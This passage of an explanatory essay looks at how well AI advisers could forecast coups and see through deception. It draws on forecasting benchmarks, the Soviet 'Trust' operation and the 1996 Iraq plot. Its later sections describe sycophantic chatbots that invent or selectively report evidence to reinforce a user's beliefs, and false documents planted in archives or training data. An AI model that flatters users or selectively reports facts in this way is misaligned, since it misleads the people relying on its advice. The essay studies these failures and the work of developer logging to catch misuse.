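Access to news also improved forecasts more than a better model did. Without news, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the Brier score from 0.708 to 0.650. Giving GPT-5.4 the tools instead lowered the score to 0.586, about twice the improvement. In the October test, six of the eight models with search beat the best model without search.

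Ye and colleagues also asked models about the same events on several dates. The average score of models with tools improved by 0.071 between the dates with the most new evidence, but by only 0.007 between those with the least. The scores of models without tools hardly changed.

The gap probably overstates how much news would help a political adviser, because Ye and colleagues kept only events for which their archive had enough evidence for an informed forecast. Events that depend on a general's private intentions would seldom qualify.

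Access to the news helps some models much more than others. In the October test, the share of error removed with search ranged from 7% for the weakest model to 31% for GPT-6 Astra. One likely reason is that some models read much more than others. A model's gain was closely related to the number of pages it read, but not to its accuracy without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but with search it read less than one page per question and gained less than most.

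The quality of the search also matters. In *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from November 2025, the weakest of several search methods did about as well as no search. Giving the model only market prices, with no news, closed about 42% of the gap between no search and the report's best search method. Prices help because they summarise what other people have found out.

Two runs of the same system can also find different evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that answered one question five times, starting from 50% each time. Its searches went in different directions, and its final estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A president who asked such an adviser only once would not see how much the answer depended on what the search happened to find.

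### When more reading does not help

Prediction markets provide a human comparison. In the September test, the market removed about 35% of the error, more than even the best model did. Traders may have known things that were not in the archive. In October, Wang and colleagues compared their models with Polymarket on 54 questions. Without search, every model did worse than the market, but with search the best three did slightly better. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the newest models can get about as much out of public information as traders do.

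Even so, the best of them removed less than a third of the error. On 76 of the 287 questions, about a quarter, the models did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast, with or without search. Some of these outcomes may have been impossible to foresee from public information on 1 July.

Geopolitics was among the subjects where search helped least. On average, searching added little or made forecasts worse, perhaps because much of the coverage is commentary and competing predictions. News about a possible coup is likely to be similar, since the generals will say nothing and many other people will speculate about what they want.

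Wang and colleagues also looked at how search led models to make errors. In some cases, the models reasoned poorly about sources, relying on a detailed but unofficial report over a newer official statement. In other cases, nearly all the sources were wrong. For example, published forecasts all overestimated one film's opening revenue, and the models repeated the mistake, which more articles of the same kind could not have corrected.

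*RAP* (2026) distinguishes more directly between missing evidence and poor use of evidence. The models searched for scientific papers to judge what researchers were paying attention to, and the experimenters calculated the answer that those papers implied. The papers contained useful information that the models' final judgements did not fully reflect. Models therefore still used evidence poorly in September 2026, even though the task involved no secrets and nobody was trying to mislead them.

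A model can also become more certain without new information. *FutureSim* (May 2026) replayed past events day by day and had GPT-5.5 update its forecasts. Without new evidence, the model kept raising its confidence in its earlier predictions, until its probabilities were less accurate than a simple reference forecast. Zhao and colleagues had seen something similar in models that thought for longer about facts they did not know. A president who asks for a new assessment every morning of a crisis may get a more confident answer each day, even if no new reports have arrived.

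## Can AI analysis see through deception?

A planted report can be worse for an adviser than no report. With no report on a general, the adviser keeps its initial estimate and can say that it doesn't know where he stands. A forged letter from him pushes that estimate towards whatever the deceiver wants, and the adviser may then think it does know. In the earlier example, the president's payoff was 0 with no informant and −0.6 when he trusted one who always said yes.

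### When a report carries no evidence

Suppose a group of exiles receives letters from a secret opposition movement in the country they fled. The movement may be genuine (G), or the secret police may be running it as a fake (F). If E is a letter from the movement, Bayes' rule says how much the letter should change the exiles' minds:

P(G | E) / P(F | E) = [P(G) / P(F)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | F)]

Reading the letter multiplies the odds that the movement is genuine by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a genuine movement would send such a letter divided by the probability that a fake one would. The odds double if a genuine movement is twice as likely to send it, and don't change if both are equally likely to.

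A good deceiver tries to send exactly what a genuine movement would send, which keeps the likelihood ratio at 1. A thousand such messages are no stronger evidence than one, because multiplying 1s together still gives 1. If the deceiver controls every channel and makes no mistakes, no analyst can detect the deception, just as no citizen in the game Mafia can identify mafia members who vote exactly as citizens do.

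Reading more can even do harm. Suppose an adviser starts out 50% sure that a movement is genuine, and thinks each letter it reads is 5% more likely to come from a genuine movement than from a fake one, when in fact both are equally likely to send it. After 100 letters, the adviser will be 99% sure that the movement is genuine.

Even fairly unreliable sources can change this quickly if the deceiver doesn't control them. Suppose the adviser thinks there is an 80% chance that the movement is genuine. It asks an observer who would report signs of the movement's work 80% of the time if it were genuine and 20% of the time if it were fake. If the observer reports no signs, the chance falls to 50%. If a second, independent observer with the same reliability also reports none, it falls to 20%.

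The observers must actually be independent, however. Suppose that if the movement is fake, there is a 50% chance that the secret police also control the observer and make him report signs of activity. A favourable report then raises the adviser's estimate that the movement is real from 80% to only 84%, compared with 94% if the observer were certain to be independent.

Real deceivers make mistakes, and an AI could help find them because it can read many letters without tiring. Suppose 2% of genuine letters contradict something in an earlier letter, compared with 6% of fake ones. If an analyst finds 12 contradictory letters out of 200, that result is about 210 times as likely if the letters are fake as if they are genuine. But the analyst has to know how often genuine letters contain contradictions, and can't learn that from the letters under suspicion.

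### The Trust

By 1921 the Bolsheviks had won the Russian civil war, and more than a million of their opponents had gone abroad. That November Alexander Yakushev, a former tsarist official working for the Soviet government, visited Tallinn and told his host, a fellow monarchist, that many other officials secretly opposed the regime. The host repeated this in a letter to monarchist leaders in Berlin. The Soviet secret police got hold of the letter, arrested Yakushev and recruited him.

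From late 1922 Yakushev travelled around Europe as the "foreign minister" of a monarchist underground known as the Trust. *The Trust* (Roth, 2025) explains that Yakushev told exiles the underground was gradually taking over the Soviet system from within, and that attacks from abroad would only unite Russians behind the Bolsheviks. The Soviet secret police had scripted these claims. The Trust also passed doctored intelligence to foreign governments, and its contacts included the Polish, Estonian, Finnish and British services. In return, exiles sent it the strength and location of their own military units, according to a 1969 CIA compilation that the agency's deputy director sent to a researcher (Gates, 1988).

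The operation collapsed in April 1927, when one of its managers, Eduard Opperput, fled to Finland and announced that Soviet intelligence had controlled the Trust from the start. Some exiles suspected that his defection was another deception. Historians still disagree about this and much else, including whether the secret police invented the underground or took over a real one. Rid (2020), in *The Trust*, considers the CIA's study the most authoritative source and notes that the account Russia's foreign intelligence service published in 1997 agrees with it on many important details.

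Some of the people Yakushev met saw through him early. Roth describes a meeting in 1922 with three representatives of General Wrangel, the most influential of the exiled commanders. Only one of the three believed Yakushev. Wrangel's political adviser took him for a police stooge, because his story seemed too well rehearsed for a man who had lived under Soviet rule for years.

Documentary evidence also emerged later. Wraga (1950), who once ran the Russian desk of Polish intelligence, describes what the service noticed in *The 'Trust' the History of a Soviet Provocation Operation*. A special bureau found that material from other sources did not support the Trust's claim that communism was fading. A border officer repeatedly reported that the Trust's activities looked suspicious. In Tallinn, a Polish captain began reading the Trust's mail on his own initiative, and its contradictions and carelessness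 about security astonished him.

In 1926 Marshal Józef Piłsudski, the new Polish war minister, had his intelligence chief demand the Soviet mobilisation plan from the Trust. It arrived several months later, and Piłsudski sent it back marked as a counterfeit. His analysts needed several more weeks to work out why it was false. The plan put the main Soviet forces on their southern flank and supported this with false figures for railway capacity.

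An AI system could have helped with much of this. It could have read every letter as it passed through Tallinn, a job that fell to one curious captain, and compared the railway figures with other records within minutes, but only if it had those records. Wraga says that foreign services neglected their own sources once the Trust was sending them answers almost every week, at little cost or risk. As they relied more on the Trust, they had less information to check its reports against.

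The Soviets also controlled one check that seemed independent. Vasily Shulgin, who had believed Yakushev in 1922, crossed secretly into Russia in December 1925 and spent several weeks there. He came back convinced that the country was reviving and the Trust was strong. But the Trust had arranged his whole journey, and the secret police edited the book he wrote about it. An adviser would therefore have been wrong to count the book as an independent source.

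Better analysis would not necessarily have changed anyone's mind. When the Poles took their doubts to General Kutepov, another exile leader, he was indignant. Soon afterwards, Wraga writes, rumours spread among the exiles that Soviet agents in Polish intelligence were trying to sabotage the monarchists' work. Wraga had an obvious interest in showing that his service was alert, and he and Roth disagree about whether Wrangel's intelligence chief believed in the Trust. But Roth also cites the historian Richard Spence, who thinks that doubts about the Trust were more common than its legend suggests. The British agent Sidney Reilly had little faith in it, but he still crossed the border in 1925 to meet its leaders and never returned.

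### Iraq, 1996

The Trust's managers had to invent an opposition and keep its story consistent for years. Saddam Hussein's security services had an easier job in 1996 because the plot against him was real and they only had to watch it.

According to Hiro, the idea came from a retired Iraqi general in Jordan whose three sons were officers in the Republican Guard, Saddam's elite force, and wanted to organise a coup. In 1994 he took the plan to the Iraqi National Accord, an exile group of former officials and soldiers that the CIA came to support. According to *The CIA's bungle in Baghdad* (Cockburn, 1997), President Clinton secretly approved $6 million for the group in January 1996. That June, before the coup could begin, Saddam's forces started arresting officers. As many as 80 may have been executed or tortured to death. A Washington source told Cockburn that a man phoned from Baghdad to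 the CIA officer running the operation, recited details of the plan and suggested that the agency go home.

The group later blamed its leader's interview in the Washington Post, which had revealed its American support. The paper published the interview on 23 June, but the group's own statement dated the first arrests to 20 June. An AI can easily find this sort of inconsistency, though here it would have helped only in investigating the failure afterwards.

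There were warnings before the arrests. Other opposition groups said that the Accord was full of government spies. Early in 1996, its chief bomb-maker recorded a video accusing his commander of working with Iraqi intelligence. CIA officers with experience of Iraq thought a coup was unlikely. The Accord had also promised a coup in 1991, supposedly led by the commander of Iraq's helicopter squadrons, according to MEIB (2001). Instead, the helicopters helped crush an uprising against Saddam.

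Each warning was easy to dismiss. Rival groups competed for the same American support and might have made the accusation even if it was false. The bomb-maker was angry because he thought his commander had underpaid him. A patient analyst would have asked how much more likely each accusation was to be made if it was true than if it was false. If each was twice as likely, and the initial chance of penetration was 20%, the two accusations together would raise that chance to 50%, or to 33% if both came from the same rumour.

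Either figure should have been enough to stop the plan. If failure is three times as bad as success is good, an attempt needs a 75% chance of success, so a 33% chance of penetration rules it out even if nothing else could go wrong. For the officers in Baghdad, failure would have been far worse than that ratio assumes. Washington had less to lose and strongly wanted to believe a coup could work. Steve Coll, who has written a book about Saddam and the CIA, told the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that successive presidents thought a coup could be a "silver bullet". A review in Open magazine quotes his judgement that the CIA "embraced hope over experience".

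A perfect lie detector might not have saved the plot against Saddam. Many of the conspirators were probably sincere and would have passed any test while Iraqi intelligence read their plans. To discover that the plot had been infiltrated, the CIA needed to know what Saddam's intelligence services knew, and the plotters could not tell it that.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed a method for problems like these, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which he described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts often choose the most plausible explanation and then collect evidence that fits it. Heuer told them to list every reasonable explanation first, then judge how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well has no diagnostic value (its likelihood ratio is 1). The analyst then tries to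 disprove the explanations and favours the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted.

Applied to the Trust, the method might have produced a table like this.

| Evidence | If the Trust was genuine | If the secret police ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters saying that communism is fading | Expected | Expected |
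| A well-known tsarist general as chairman | Expected | Possible, under threat |
| Easy border crossings for its agents | Surprising | Expected |
| No sign of communist decline in separate Polish reports | Surprising | Expected |
| False railway figures in the mobilisation plan | Surprising | Expected |

The letters made up most of the file, but they don't help show which explanation is right. The method also involves looking for missing evidence. Here, the Soviet police never seemed to find the Trust, even though people discussed it openly in European capitals.

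Heuer warned analysts not to reject deception merely because they see no evidence of it, since a good deception leaves little. The advice is sound, but an adviser that suspected every source would learn nothing from any of them. The list of possible explanations also has to include the right one. If the CIA's analysts had considered only whether the Accord was genuine or fake, they would have missed the possibility that it was genuine but infiltrated.

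An AI system could fill in such a table for 100,000 documents, which no human team could do. But each entry is a judgement about how a secret policeman or a real conspirator would behave, and a model that misjudges this will repeat the mistake in every row.

### How well do AI systems handle deception?

The evidence on whether AI can detect lies is mixed. Loconte and colleagues' average accuracy of 74% was for separate statements, half of them false. A deception campaign like the Trust mixes true and false reports for years, so a detector would have to find the few important lies among many accurate details.

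Other tests, like the party game The Chameleon, involve opponents who hide things. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches of a small war game against each other. Each model saw only what was near its own units and buildings, and could send its opponent true or false messages. Each side's uranium stock was secret, so either could bluff about how close it was to a nuclear strike.

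About 58% of the models' illegal moves came from errors about hidden or changed facts, such as acting on a square they couldn't see or giving orders to a unit that no longer existed. Ricci therefore treats illegal moves as a measure of how well a model tracks the situation. An adviser that loses track of what it has been told will struggle to notice when a source changes its story. The models exchanged many messages, but only one match ended in an agreed peace. Justified distrust may have prevented agreement, or the models may simply have favored winning over peace.

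This is indirect evidence, since Ricci did not test whether models could spot a lie. The figure is a share of the errors, not of all 5,258 actions, and no model played more than 15 matches. On each turn, models saw only the current board, the results of their last turn and a record of recent diplomacy, so a system with a full archive might do better. A more direct test would give models a large file containing some planted documents and one independent source that contradicts them, then compare their conclusions with the best that anyone could reach from the same file.

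Existing research suggests that detecting deception depends heavily on how models weigh sources. WARBENCH and the October forecasting test showed that models can ignore a conflict between reports or give more weight to a detailed unofficial report than to an official statement. A forger can easily make a false report detailed and confident.

AI also helps forgers. Contradictions exposed the Trust's letters because its officers had to remember what they had written before. A language model can check each new letter against all the earlier ones. If that cut the share of fake letters with contradictions from 6% to 2%, the same as for genuine ones, contradictions in the 200 letters from the earlier example would no longer help show whether they were fake. The Soviet police also needed a staff of officers and agents to run the Trust, but a model can now produce thousands of documents that seem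 to come from unconnected people. If false documents get into an archive that an AI adviser searches, or into its training data, the adviser may find the same falsehood in many sources that seem independent.

AI is likely to catch careless deceivers more often than human analysts do, but may do little better than those analysts against careful ones. The most useful evidence against a careful deceiver is whatever is hard to fake, such as a railway's actual traffic or the word of someone the deceiver can't reach.

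### The client is a source too

An adviser usually gets most of their information from the person asking for help. Clients leave things out because they are embarrassed, mistaken or hopeful, and some lie. A client who says nothing false can still mislead an adviser as badly as the gate guard in the alleged Nigerian plot misled the man who was paying him.

If the commander would in fact oppose the president, an average of ten of the 25 clues, each 60% reliable, will still wrongly suggest support. If the president passes on only those ten, an adviser that assumes they are all the clues will put the chance of support at 99%. If it knew that the president had held back 15 unfavourable clues, it would put the chance at about 16%. Each of the ten clues accurately describes something the commander said or did, so checking them individually would not reveal the problem. The adviser has to ask how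 many clues there were and who chose these ten.

Forethought argues that AI systems will by default have much less context than people and will be easier to fool. A minister has read the morning papers, knows the president's habits and may have heard a conflicting account from a colleague. An AI system may know only what its training data and the current conversation contain. Forethought warns that people could give it false information about recent events or train it further on false claims. With further training, even the system's background knowledge would come from a source that the client controls.

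### An adviser that agrees too much

An AI system can also repeat the client's own beliefs back as advice. AI systems tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with what users say, partly because developers train them on feedback from users who like agreement. Rulers already have subordinates who flatter them, and an AI system could add to the flattery while seeming neutral.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. The user wants to know which of two claims is true and starts out thinking them equally likely. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A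 sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make something up. The user then updates by Bayes' rule and states an opinion again.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic, because the user's first opinion decided the result. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot. They cite an earlier measurement that found sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading models, though the rates for newer models may differ.

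Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but did not remove it, because it could still choose which true facts to report. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. They could often detect heavy flattery and discount it, but then had no reliable source left and stayed close to 50%. Moderate flattery was harder to detect and still misled some of them. A chatbot that chose among true facts misled these users more than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

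The study used simulated users, whereas real users can close the conversation and ask somebody else. A president may have fewer opportunities to do that than most people. If the president says every morning that the army is loyal, an agreeable AI adviser can reply each time with a true story about a loyal regiment. After a hundred accurate reports the president is certain, although the adviser was not trying to persuade anyone. Asking the AI to argue the opposite case would help, as would asking about the army's loyalty without revealing an opinion.

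### When the client hides an unlawful purpose

A one-sided account can also keep an AI system from recognising what it is helping with. Suppose a president asks for a plan to protect parliament from terrorists, with soldiers at every entrance. The president might fear an attack or might want to keep lawmakers out. If the request would be worded the same way in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the request contains no evidence of which motive is behind it. Greater intelligence does not help the system here, just as it did not help with the perfect letters.

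Forethought recognises this difficulty in its proposals for preventing AI-enabled coups. It recommends training AI systems to follow the law, but notes that a system may lack the context to judge whether an action is legal, and that in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree. Some steps towards a coup look much like lawful lobbying, and misuse may become visible only over many sessions. Forethought therefore wants AI developers to keep logs and review patterns of use alongside information about each user's role and duties. This review gives the developer evidence that the client did not select, but it is less useful when the client runs the AI company or controls the logs.

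The system can look for independent evidence if it has access to any. Court rulings, parliamentary records and news reports might show that no terrorist threat exists, or that lawmakers are about to vote on removing the president. The system could also ask for confirmation from the speaker of parliament before planning anything that involves troops. A president's refusal to allow this would be some evidence of a plot, because involving the speaker would expose a plot but usually wouldn't hinder a lawful plan. However, real emergencies can also require secrecy.

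A client who hides the purpose of a plan gets worse advice. If a president falsely tells an AI adviser that soldiers are being sent to protect lawmakers, the adviser will assume that the lawmakers will cooperate, that the courts will approve and that officers will have no reason to refuse. All three assumptions may be wrong, and they concern what the president most needs to know. Deception matters less for narrow questions, such as what an emergency law says, because the answer doesn't depend on why the client is asking. But soldiers' willingness to obey depends a great deal on whether they think an order is lawful, so a president who lies about the order gets a forecast of how they would respond to a different one. Telling the truth would avoid this problem but give a well-designed system grounds to refuse to help.
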